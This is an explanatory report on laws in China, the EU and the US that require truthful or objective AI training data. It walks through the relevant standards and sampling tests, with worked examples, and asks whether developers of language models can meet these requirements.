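# Legal Requirements for Truthful or Objective AI Training Data, and Whether They Can Be Met

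## What would it mean for training data to be true or objective?

Training data is the material that a developer feeds directly to an AI model during training. Since 2023 several governments have made rules about how truthful that material or the finished model must be. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires certain data sets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". In the United States, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to write truthfulness and neutrality into their contracts for language models.

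A requirement that data be true or objective suits some data well. A hospital's table of blood pressures is accurate if the numbers match what the nurses measured. But a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from novels, sermons, product reviews, jokes, court judgments that quote lying witnesses, and encyclopedia articles about the flat Earth. Much of this material isn't presented as true, and some of it accurately reports false claims. Whether a developer can comply therefore depends on what "true" or "objective" means for such a collection, and on the stage of making a model at which the rule applies.

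### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, divides AI development into stages: collecting and curating data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a usable system, releasing it, and monitoring it afterwards.

Most of the text comes from the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual starting point, Common Crawl, as a non-profit snapshot of the web with billions of pages. A web-scale corpus is a collection of billions of documents, taken mostly from automated copies of the public web. At this stage a law can regulate where the text comes from, for instance by requiring lawful sources. It can do little to regulate what the text contains, because nobody has read it.

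The developer then filters out documents by keyword, source, classifier or human check. Few companies publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI has published its whole pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. The developers blocked web addresses associated with spam and adult content, then dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, which fell to 9.7 billion after copies and near-copies were removed. None of these steps tests for truth, so a tidy page of invented history can pass them all. They could also remove a correct table of boiling points because it has too few letters.

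The team then trained a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to score each page for quality. They used chat logs and collections of questions with answers as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of the rest. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, and a confident, well-written falsehood can resemble one too. Ettinger and colleagues used the scores to discard low-scoring pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The final mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. About 76 percent of it came from web pages, about 14 percent from academic documents, and 0.04 percent from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

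Developers can also filter by subject, and how much they remove depends heavily on the method. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous knowledge from training data, compared a keyword list alone with a keyword list followed by a classifier that checked the flagged documents. In the last part of pretraining, the list alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, while the two-step version removed 4.96 percent, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the keywords had flagged. For a legislator, filtering is the most accessible stage for regulating content, because an inspector can examine a keyword list or sample what the filter let through.

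In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole data mix. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. This process rewards correct predictions of the next token, whether or not the text is accurate. A rule can reach this stage only through the data that goes in and the records the developer keeps. Some of that data may not be human writing. Ettinger and colleagues followed their main run with 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of which was synthetic, meaning generated by software or other models.

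Post-training uses smaller, selected datasets or ratings to shape how the model answers. Developers show it example answers to imitate, tell it which of two replies is better, and reward it for correct solutions in mathematics or code. People, or other models acting for them, judge individual items at this stage, so a law can require written labelling rules and spot checks. The developer then adds other software around the model, including filters that block harmful questions or replies. A regulator can test this finished service by asking it questions, without seeing any training data.

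### Five senses of true and objective data

Suppose a corpus contains this post from a diabetes forum: "My dad has stopped taking his insulin because he's convinced cinnamon does the same job." The writer is honest and the father does believe this, but cinnamon is not a substitute for insulin. Is the post true data?

The most literal standard requires each statement in the data to be correct. By that standard, the post's sentence is correct as a whole, but the clause inside it is not. The international data-quality standards do not specify whether to judge the sentence or the clause. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) reports that they define accuracy as how correctly data represents "the true value of the intended attribute of a concept or event". In a table, the column heading fixes the intended attribute, so the cinnamon entry is accurate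 under "what the patient believes" but an error under "what treats diabetes". A web page has no column heading to show which attribute is intended.

The standards' quality measures are also hard to calculate. Most divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. Jung and colleagues point out that, for one of the accuracy measures, the standard leaves open how to decide that a value is accurate. The numerator for that measure is therefore unclear. With a web-scale corpus the denominator is unclear too, because nobody has specified which sentences of a novel or a quarrel need to be accurate.

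Data-protection law has faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. Guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, allows a misdiagnosis to stay in a patient's file after doctors have corrected it, provided that the record does not mislead about the facts. A record of a wrong opinion can likewise be accurate if it makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. Under the ICO's *Use accurate personal information*, a deliberate falsehood in satire or parody is also unlikely to breach the accuracy principle if the context makes the falsehood obvious. By these standards the cinnamon post easily counts as accurate, because "he's convinced" marks the claim as the father's. Not all privacy specialists would be so lenient with opinions. The IAPP's *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions* rejects the view that only proven facts can be accurate or inaccurate.

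But a marking that satisfies a lawyer may have little effect on a model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that asserted falsehoods, some of which opened with a notice that the document was false. The notice weakened the models' acceptance of egregious falsehoods but had surprisingly little effect on plausible ones. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false. The training text was concentrated and written to implant particular claims, so the results do not show that one stray forum post would teach a model anything about cinnamon. They do give a regulator some reason to care about a false clause even when the sentence containing it is true.

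A second sense concerns labels, the tags that people or programs attach to items, such as "tumour" on a scan. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes labels in the material that should be as free of errors as possible. Raw web text has no labels, and in pretraining the next word of the text serves as the answer the model is trained to predict. Filtering and post-training introduce labels, and whether a label is correct depends on the question it is meant to answer. For the cinnamon post, "contains a false medical claim" is correct but "spreads misinformation" is not.

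Automatic labelling has often confused the two. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers could apply the philosophical distinction between using words and mentioning them. GPT-4, the best model in the test, wrongly flagged as misinformation about 10 percent of the replies that rebutted it. A specialised fake-news classifier flagged 98 percent. Those systems are now old, but newer ones have shown a related confusion. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten openly downloadable models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believed X. The right answer is always yes. When X was false, the models answered correctly only 48 percent of the time, averaged over four plain verbs of belief. Adding an instruction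 not to fact-check raised that to 81 percent. The study did not test the leading commercial models, but the size of the improvement suggests that much of the trouble lies in which question the model answers, and that a labelling scheme that states its question exactly will do considerably better than one that asks for "false content".

A third standard is the reliability of the source, which is probably the easiest for developers to apply. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025) compares the data-quality standard ISO/IEC 25012 with working software. ISO/IEC 25012 separates credibility from accuracy and counts the truthfulness of a datum's origin as part of credibility. An anonymous forum is less credible than a medical journal on this measure, though it may be the better source on what patients believe. The ICO's *Accuracy of training data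 and model outputs* defines "ground truth" as content that trusted sources can verify, which in effect means judging a statement by its source. This is practical because a developer can rank websites but cannot check trillions of words. However, it lets in errors from trusted sources and excludes truths found elsewhere. According to the ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence*, developers sometimes weight text from social media and forums by how much engagement it attracted, which measures neither truth nor reliability.

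Data can also be true in the way that an opinion poll is true, by representing the population it came from. This is a property of the whole collection rather than of any single post. If some people with diabetes trust cinnamon as a treatment, deleting every post that says so gives a false picture of people with diabetes, although a strict statement-by-statement standard might require it. Developers who replied to the ICO's consultation described a similar conflict, arguing that training only on accurate personal data would make the data less diverse and so harm performance. Whether data is representative also depends on the population chosen, which could be patients, internet users or web pages. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately made their corpus unrepresentative of the web. They kept only English text and raised science and software well above their natural share, because small trial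 models scored better that way.

"Objective" often refers to a fifth standard, a balanced range of viewpoints. Again, this standard applies to the corpus as a whole, not to a single post. A corpus with equal numbers of posts for and against replacing insulin with cinnamon would be balanced but dangerous. A corpus that left out one side of the debate over whether the state should pay for insulin would be unbalanced even if every sentence in it were correct. Anyone who wants a balanced corpus must therefore first decide which questions are open, and they cannot get that answer from the data.

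### Rules on data, process and output

A legislator who wants truthful AI can write three kinds of rules. Data rules set requirements for the training data, process rules set the steps the developer must take, and output rules limit what the finished model may output.

The three kinds of rule treat the cinnamon post differently. Under a data rule, an inspector has to decide whether the post is an error, which requires choosing one of the senses above. Under a process rule, the inspector checks whether the developer had a procedure for forum text and followed it. The ICO leans toward this approach when it expects developers to know whether their data about people consists of current facts, historical information, inferences, opinions or AI-generated material. Under an output rule, the inspector ignores the post and asks the chatbot whether cinnamon can replace insulin. A developer who trained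 on a thousand such posts complies if the chatbot answers no.

Actual laws mix these types of rule. China's central government requires providers to take "effective measures" towards making training data true and objective, and it also regulates outputs. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act combines a data rule with a list of process rules, but only for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring or medical devices, where the Act imposes its strictest duties. Vought's memorandum mainly regulates the outputs of models that the US government buys, and it deals with training mostly by letting agencies request information about it.

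A requirement's qualifying words matter as much as its type. A duty to "increase" truth needs a baseline, and a duty to remove errors "to the best extent possible" depends largely on what the developer tried, which makes a rule about data partly a rule about process. Article 10 also judges data "in view of the intended purpose". For a narrow system, that purpose largely specifies what the data should represent, as a column heading does. A tool that summarises patients' worries needs the cinnamon post, but a tool that recommends doses would be safer without it or with a correction beside it. A general-purpose AI model, the EU's term for a model that can do many different tasks, may be used in both tools, and its developer has to choose the data before knowing that.

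## What does China require of training data?

Chinese law addresses the truth of training data in a single clause, Article 7(4) of the Interim Measures, which the central government issued in July 2023 and brought into force that August. It requires "effective measures" towards truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The Measures define none of these four words, and technical standards supply almost all the detail.

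Even the first term is uncertain, because the Chinese word, *zhenshixing*, can mean that a statement is true or that a thing is genuine. English translations of the Measures and the standards render it as "truth", "veracity" or "authenticity". If it means authenticity, a newspaper page reporting a harvest that never happened qualifies as long as the paper really printed it. A developer with good records of where its pages came from could then meet much of the requirement without checking whether their contents are true.

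### From ensuring truth to taking "effective measures"

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a stricter first version of the clause as a draft in April 2023. The draft required providers to "be able to ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", and required generated content to be "true and accurate" (translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). Taken literally, the draft would have put a provider in breach for one false page among billions, however careful the provider had been.

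The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) objected to the output half of this requirement. It warned that too much emphasis on truthful output could place onerous duties on providers, since hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, seemed unavoidable at the time. The objection applies at least as well to pretraining data, because providers cannot read through a training corpus the way they can test a chatbot's answers.

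The final text replaced both guarantees with a duty to take effective measures. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes the change as a move from prescriptive, outcome-based requirements to a process-based standard. The drafters also removed a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced non-compliant content, and changed the ban on "false information" in outputs to a ban on "fake and harmful information". If that phrase covers only falsehoods that do harm, the final text no longer prohibits harmless errors, such as a wrong date for a battle.

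*Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) observes that many provisions lack operational detail and depend on later rules, standards or guidelines. One of its examples is the "accuracy and reliability" of generated content, the phrase that replaced "true and accurate".

### Political content, and who has to comply

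The drafters did not soften the rules on political content in the same way. Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses generative AI to uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve values that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also prohibits several kinds of content, including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the nation's image and ethnic hatred. Article 9 makes providers responsible for what their models generate as if they had produced it themselves, which Zou and Zhang call a first in Chinese regulation. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. The Measures impose no such duties for content that is merely inaccurate.

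Articles 4 and 7(4) can conflict. A correct account of a famine or a mining disaster may harm the nation's image, but leaving such accounts out makes a provider's corpus less representative of what people have written and less balanced in viewpoint. The Measures don't specify which article prevails, but a cautious provider will probably leave out disputed accounts, because Article 4 contains prohibitions while Article 7(4) requires only effort.

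These requirements apply only to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that other companies reach through a programming interface. Companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. For example, a bank that trains a model for its own analysts does not have to comply with Article 7(4), but it would if it put the same model into an app for its customers. The April draft had a wider scope than the final text. Separate state rules take precedence for news, publishing, film and the arts.

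Zou and Zhang report criticism that the definition of a provider is too broad, because it covers companies that develop the underlying models as well as those that build services on them. Public services register under the Measures through a procedure called filing, which 1,245 services had completed by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

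### How GB/T 45654 tests the data

The numerical tests come mainly from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025; the Measures themselves contain none. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology—Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek are among the standard's listed drafters, so some of the companies that face the tests helped to write them.

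The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* lists it that way. The standard's two appendices, which contain the list of risks and the assessment methods, are both labeled "for reference". Formally, then, no provider has to use the sampling tests described below. But the introduction says that the standard supports filing and evaluation, and a provider that ignored it would presumably need another way to satisfy the regulator.

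Before collecting from a source, the provider assesses a random sample of its content. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the Chinese legal category of banned or discouraged content, the provider must not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples again, and if more than 5 percent contains such information, it must not train on the data it collected. An assessor later examines at least a tenth of the provider's records of these tests.

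A "source" can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. A developer that crawls the web itself would have to test every site separately, but one that downloads a collection such as Common Crawl could apparently treat it all as one source. For this step, the standard accepts keyword or classifier checks in place of human ones and sets no minimum sample. A sample of 100 pages from a site near the 5 percent limit would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

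The provider must also use several sources for each language and each type of data. If it uses foreign data, it must combine this "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. "Foreign" means from outside mainland China, so newspapers from Taiwan and Hong Kong count. This rule serves diversity more directly than the other three qualities listed in Article 7(4). However, it measures diversity by place of origin and number of suppliers, so two sources with identical opinions would satisfy it.

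Next the provider filters all the data to remove illegal and unhealthy information, using keywords, classifiers, human spot checks or other methods. The appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It should include at least 200 for each of eight political and public-order risks, including the dissemination of "false and harmful information". No word is false in itself, so the keywords for that risk can only match subjects or phrases that tend to accompany known rumours. They will flag a page that debunks a rumour as readily as one that spreads it. Gligorić and colleagues found the same confusion in automatic classifiers.

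Finally, the provider tests the data that remains after filtering, which must pass both a human and a software check. For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software examines at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent must pass. The standard calls the pass rate the "qualified rate."

Most of this procedure comes from TC260-003, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a copy of that document in an archive of AI laws, shows what has changed. In 2024 the sampling tests were requirements and the list of risks was normative, meaning part of the rules themselves. The document described its contents as requirements that providers must follow, and Zou and Zhang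 call it mandatory. But it let a provider that did not meet a requirement explain how other measures achieved the same safety effect, an option the 2025 text no longer mentions.

The 2024 document called for a sample of 4,000 items from the whole corpus. The new 2025 standard calls for 4,000 per type of data, or 16,000 for a model trained on text, images, audio and video. The drafters dropped a ban on training with information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. That ban seems to have excluded foreign sites such as Wikipedia. Text from those sites must still pass the filters.

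### What a sample of 4,000 can establish

A pass mark of 96 percent allows 160 failures in 4,000 items. If the sample is random, the margin of error near that mark, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percentage points. The size of the corpus has almost no effect on this figure, which is why a few thousand items can stand in for billions. A corpus in which 3 percent of items are bad would produce about 120 failures and would nearly always pass. At 4.5 percent it would produce about 180 and pass roughly one time in fifteen, and at 5 percent it would almost never pass. As an estimate of the overall share of bad items, the human check is quite good.

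If 3 percent of a billion-document corpus is unacceptable, the corpus contains 30 million bad documents and still passes the human check. The automated check looks stricter, because it requires 98 percent of the documents to be acceptable and a perfect classifier would find only 97 percent. The corpus would pass only if the software missed at least a third of the bad documents.

It may well do so. The standard's appendix describes using classifiers both to filter the data and to assess it afterwards. If a provider has already removed everything that its classifier recognises as bad, running the same classifier again will find very little. Sampling 100 million documents makes the random error negligible, but it doesn't help find content that the classifier cannot recognise. The more independent evidence comes from people reading 4,000 items, which would take about 67 hours at a minute per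 item, a small expense for a company that can afford to train a model.

Both rates also combine every kind of risk into one figure, so they reveal little about any particular falsehood. Suppose that 100,000 documents in the billion repeat the same invented claim. They make up 0.01 percent of the corpus, so a sample of 4,000 would contain 0.4 of them on average, and about two times in three it would contain none.

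The standard also doesn't specify whether an item is a paragraph, a web page or a book. Longer items are more likely to contain something bad, so a provider that split its documents into short pieces before sampling would usually report a higher qualified rate for the same text.

### What the tests count as a failure

The tests mostly don't check for falsehood. The 5 percent test for sources covers 29 risks, listed under four headings in the standard's appendix. A.1 lists eight risks related to socialist values, security and public order, A.2 lists nine kinds of discrimination, A.3 lists five commercial violations, and A.4 lists seven infringements of other people's rights. Only one of the 29 refers to falsehood, the "false and harmful information" in A.1.

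Several of the others typically involve true statements. Leaked trade secrets and many invasions of privacy do damage because the information is accurate. The forum post about the father who replaced his insulin with cinnamon could fail as false and harmful information, or as a danger to health. If it identified the father, it could also fail for accurately revealing his medical condition. A page that put the Battle of Waterloo in 1825 would pass, even though the date is wrong.

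The appendix lists inaccuracy as a risk, but under a fifth heading, A.5, which the source test does not cover. A.5 concerns services with high safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. Its two risks are content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception" and content that contains no gross errors but cannot help the user.

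It is unclear whether the 4,000-item check counts these two. The only definition of the qualified rate appears in a note about model outputs, and it covers all 31 risks. The official Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), uses the same term for outputs and training data, which suggests that the rate for training data also covers all 31. TC260-003 likewise defined its sampling rate over all 31.

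However, the check is meant to test the filtering, which only has to remove illegal and unhealthy information, mainly the 29 categories. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), a translation of the 2024 draft of a companion standard, has a check of the same size with the same pass marks and expressly counts 29 categories. The smaller number is also more practical, because a reviewer who failed every web page that "cannot help the user" would reject a great deal of harmless text. An assessor could defend either count, but even checking against the larger one would catch only gross errors, and arguably only those relevant to sensitive services.

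### Where truth and accuracy reappear

Annotation, used mostly in post-training, means labelling data and, for language models, writing example answers to sample questions. GB/T 45654 requires the rules for "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to perform tasks, to guide annotators towards data that is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, the same four words used in Article 7(4). The provider must spot-check every batch. Annotators must redo any batch found to contain inaccurate content, and the provider must discard any batch found to contain illegal or unhealthy information.

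The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), a separate standard on annotation numbered GB/T 45674-2025, is more specific. It requires factual statements in answers to be accurate, including those about geography, history and science. When annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes and records the final decision. This is practical for a few thousand answers, and it is close to what most people would mean by checking for truth.

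That standard illustrates the inaccuracy risk in A.5 with an uncontroversial example, a request for instructions on building a perpetual-motion machine. The good answer explains that such machines are physically impossible, and the bad one gives design steps. The example for ordinary functional annotation is a request to describe Beijing to a visitor. The approved answer praises the city's "unique charm" and recommends it as a superb place to experience Chinese civilisation. That answer may be accurate, but it is promotional, which suggests that the drafters did not take "objective" to mean neutral in tone.

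Under GB/T 45654, providers should take technical measures to bring the finished model's outputs closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Agreement with mainstream opinion is easier to check than truth, and in settled areas of science mainstream opinion is usually true. When it is wrong, this test counts true claims as errors, as it would have done with continental drift in 1920. Outside science, the standard doesn't define whose perception is mainstream. Because the Chinese state supervises the press, mainstream opinion may be hard to tell from the official position.

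The accuracy requirement has no pass mark. An assessor checks that the provider's technical plan includes measures to improve accuracy. Numerical tests do apply to the outputs for safety and refusals, using banks of questions that the provider should update every month.

| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human review and 1,000 for software | 90% |
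| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Inaccuracy carries little weight in the first of these tests. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on the inaccuracy risk, so a model that got all 20 badly wrong and answered everything else safely would score about 99 percent. The third test limits a provider's ability to avoid risky answers by having the model refuse, because its questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model has to answer questions on these subjects, and its answers must be free of the risks in A.1.

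### What the later rules add

The Interim Measures were still the basis for filing in November 2026, and China had no general AI law to replace them. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law now has an article on AI, but that the article sets no detailed duties. It also reports that the legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026 both mention an AI law, but that no official draft has been published. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links the year's tighter enforcement to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. One set of these rules, on services that imitate human interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Российская газета's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026).

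The companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, covers truth more fully. Its final text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025). It took effect on the same day as GB/T 45654. It repeats the 5 percent limit and the 4,000-item check, and it requires every training batch that uses foreign data to include domestic data too.

Some of its additions are hard to apply to a web-scale corpus. One requires each source to supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, where text in a single language counts as one type. If each website is a source, a developer could use at most 100 websites per language. The rule is workable only if "source" means something much larger, such as an entire crawl.

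The standard also adds a check of at least 1,000 items after filtering. This sample should contain no illegal or unhealthy information, unless the provider has recorded the offending items and kept them out of training. If 3 percent of the items in a corpus were bad, the sample would contain about 30 of them. For a 95 percent chance that the sample contains none, the corpus would need fewer than about one bad item in 20,000. On a strict reading, this makes the 4 percent tolerance in the larger check pointless. The drafters may have meant inspectors to sample data that still includes flagged items, and to confirm that the provider has excluded them.

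The standard is clearer about post-training data, which providers must check for "wrong knowledge". In specialist fields, they must also look for misstatements, hidden misleading content and fabrications. When they train on AI-generated text, they must assess the risk of hallucination and deal with any false knowledge they find. Inspectors verify the checks on collected data by sampling at least a tenth of the records. These duties are all in the chapter on post-training, so the hallucination check does not seem to cover synthetic text that a developer adds earlier, as Ettinger and colleagues did.

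One duty does extend to pretraining. The final standard requires a *zhenshixing* assessment of all training data, using the same word as Article 7(4), and a provider that has not carried one out fails the general requirements. The 2024 draft had no such rule. The rule directly follows a clause on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a dataset, and this placement lends some support to reading the word as "genuineness". The standard sets no method for the assessment and no minimum result, so a provider that found a tenth of its corpus false and trained on it anyway would still meet this requirement. Inspectors look at design documents, logs and equipment to see whether the assessment took place.

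## What does the European Union require?

The European Union has two narrow rules rather than a general duty of truth like the one in China's Interim Measures. Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for data used to develop high-risk AI systems, but will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires information about identifiable people to be accurate. Neither rule covers a web page that misdates the Battle of Waterloo, unless the page is used to develop a high-risk system, such as one that marks history exams.

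### Article 10, clause by clause

If a high-risk system involves training a model, paragraph 1 requires its training, validation and testing data to meet the Article's criteria. Developers use validation data to tune a model and compare versions of it, and testing data to measure how well the finished system works. For systems that involve no training, such as those built from hand-written rules, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to the testing data.

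Paragraph 2 is a process rule. It requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to manage its data in a way "appropriate for the intended purpose". Points (a) to (e) list what this management must cover:

- the design choices;
- how the provider collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them;
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating;
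- the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent";
- whether enough suitable data exist.

The fourth item matters most for truth because it makes the provider state what the data are supposed to measure, which is information that a web page lacks. Once a provider has recorded that a column called "rating" is supposed to measure a worker's output, an inspector can ask which ratings are wrong.

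Points (f) and (g) require the provider to examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Under point (h), the provider must identify gaps and shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The paragraph sets no sample sizes or pass marks, so an inspector has far fewer numerical requirements to check than under the Chinese standards.

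A provider often cannot check for bias against an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, and the GDPR restricts the use of such information. Article 10 used to contain an exception for this purpose, which legislators have moved to a new provision. That provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets providers use sensitive data where "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. Legislators also extended the exception to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use high-risk systems.

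Paragraph 3 sets four criteria, all judged in view of the intended purpose. Data sets must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and as complete and error-free as possible. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Several data sets can meet these criteria in combination. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the setting where the system will operate. For example, a recruitment tool trained on applications to German engineering firms would probably need other data before a Portuguese hotel chain could use it.

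The short summary that the European Commission publishes above the Article's text omits the qualifiers and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary isn't binding, but someone who read only the summary would think that the EU requires perfect data, which the Commission originally proposed.

### How the rule on errors got its qualifier

| Version | Wording on errors | What it asks of a provider |
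|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "free of errors and complete" | No errors at all |
| Council position, December 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" | As few errors as possible |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" | A suitable check |
| Final Act, 2024 | The Council's wording, judged "in view of the intended purpose" | As few errors as possible, given the system's use |

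Technology companies and their trade associations objected that nobody could comply with the 2021 wording because no large data set is free of errors. The proposal's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, were already milder and tied the test to the system's purpose. When the Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its version, it said its changes made the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, more technically feasible and less burdensome.

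Parliament's wording was closer to a process rule. An inspector could have checked whether the provider vetted the data and whether the method suited the task, without deciding how many errors were too many. The drawback is that a provider might vet its data properly, find that a tenth of the records were wrong and train on them anyway. China's companion standard on training data has the same weakness. The final Act avoids it because compliance depends on the state of the data.

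The qualifier answers the objection that compliance was impossible. It also allows for deliberate errors, which developers sometimes introduce to protect privacy, such as by adding random noise to people's ages. *Recital 67* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states explicitly that the requirement for complete and error-free data should not affect privacy-preserving techniques.

But the Act doesn't define an error, and "possible" is a demanding test. If checking a record by hand takes two minutes, a provider could check 10,000 records in about 333 hours, which is plainly possible. A million records would take one person about 17 working years, which is also possible for a company willing to hire enough people, and Article 10(3) contains no exception for unreasonable cost. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which would help a provider that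 followed normal practice in its field. Until a court ruling or a standard clarifies this, a careful provider can't be sure when it may stop checking.

### "Error" and "complete" in a hiring data set

Imagine a company that builds a tool to rank applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. The company has 10,000 past applications. Each one records the applicant's experience, whether they held a forklift licence and whether they got the job. For the 1,000 people hired, the company also has a manager's rating after one year.

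Some errors here are easy to define. If the licence column contains "no" but the applicant sent in a valid licence, the entry is wrong. Payroll records can show whether the employer hired someone. With enough time, the company could estimate the error rate in both columns from a sample and correct the errors it found.

The ratings are harder to assess. A manager who disliked a worker may have rated them "poor", and the data set may record that rating accurately. The entry is correct if the column is meant to represent the manager's opinion, but it may be wrong if the column is meant to represent the worker's performance, and checking that would require evidence from outside the data set. The provider chooses between these meanings when it states its assumptions under paragraph 2(d), but its choice is limited because Recital 67 defines the intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions,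 sales material and technical documentation. A company that advertises a tool for finding the best performers will struggle to argue that its ratings represent only managers' opinions.

"Complete" also has more than one meaning. Blank cells and lost applications are gaps in the ordinary sense, and the company can try to fill them. But it cannot obtain job ratings for the 9,000 rejected applicants, because they never did the job. If the employer nearly always rejected applicants without a school certificate, the data set contains almost no evidence of how such people would have performed. The words "to the best extent possible" excuse the missing ratings, but paragraph 2(h) still requires the company to identify the gap if it prevents compliance, and to consider remedies such as a trial period for some of the applicants it would usually reject.

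Even perfect records would not settle whether the tool is fair. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, gives an example with two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in the first and 20 in the second. A tool that recommends 30 from each group treats the groups alike in one sense, but at least 10 of the people it recommends from the second must be unqualified. A tool that recommends 80 percent of the qualified people in each group, and no one else, selects 40 from the first and 16 from the second.

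Suppose this second tool also wrongly recommends 10 percent of the unqualified people in each group, which adds 5 people from the first group and 8 from the second. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but its recommendations are right 89 percent of the time for the first group (40 of 45) and only 67 percent for the second (16 of 24). Even with accurate numbers, someone has to choose which kind of equality matters, and Article 10 leaves that choice open.

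The duty to mitigate bias can conflict with accuracy. An employer that discriminated for years may have a correct record of its decisions, and Recital 67 mentions historical data as a source of bias. To train a fairer tool, the provider may have to give some records extra weight, or replace correct labels such as "not hired" with an estimate of what a fair employer would have decided. The test in paragraph 3 allows this if "error" means a departure from the intended purpose, but if it means a mismatch with the personnel files, the changed labels are errors.

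### The same words on a general text corpus

A web-scale corpus might contain thousands of reference letters, many of them describing someone as the best colleague the writer ever had. The company could label such a letter "referee's opinion" in the hiring data set or call the referee, but nobody has decided what a letter in the corpus is supposed to measure. In pretraining, the right answer is the next word the writer used, and by that standard the only errors in the corpus are garbled or truncated text.

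Treating every false factual claim as an error instead would bring back the difficulty with the cinnamon post. The intended purpose of a general-purpose model is too broad to resolve that difficulty.

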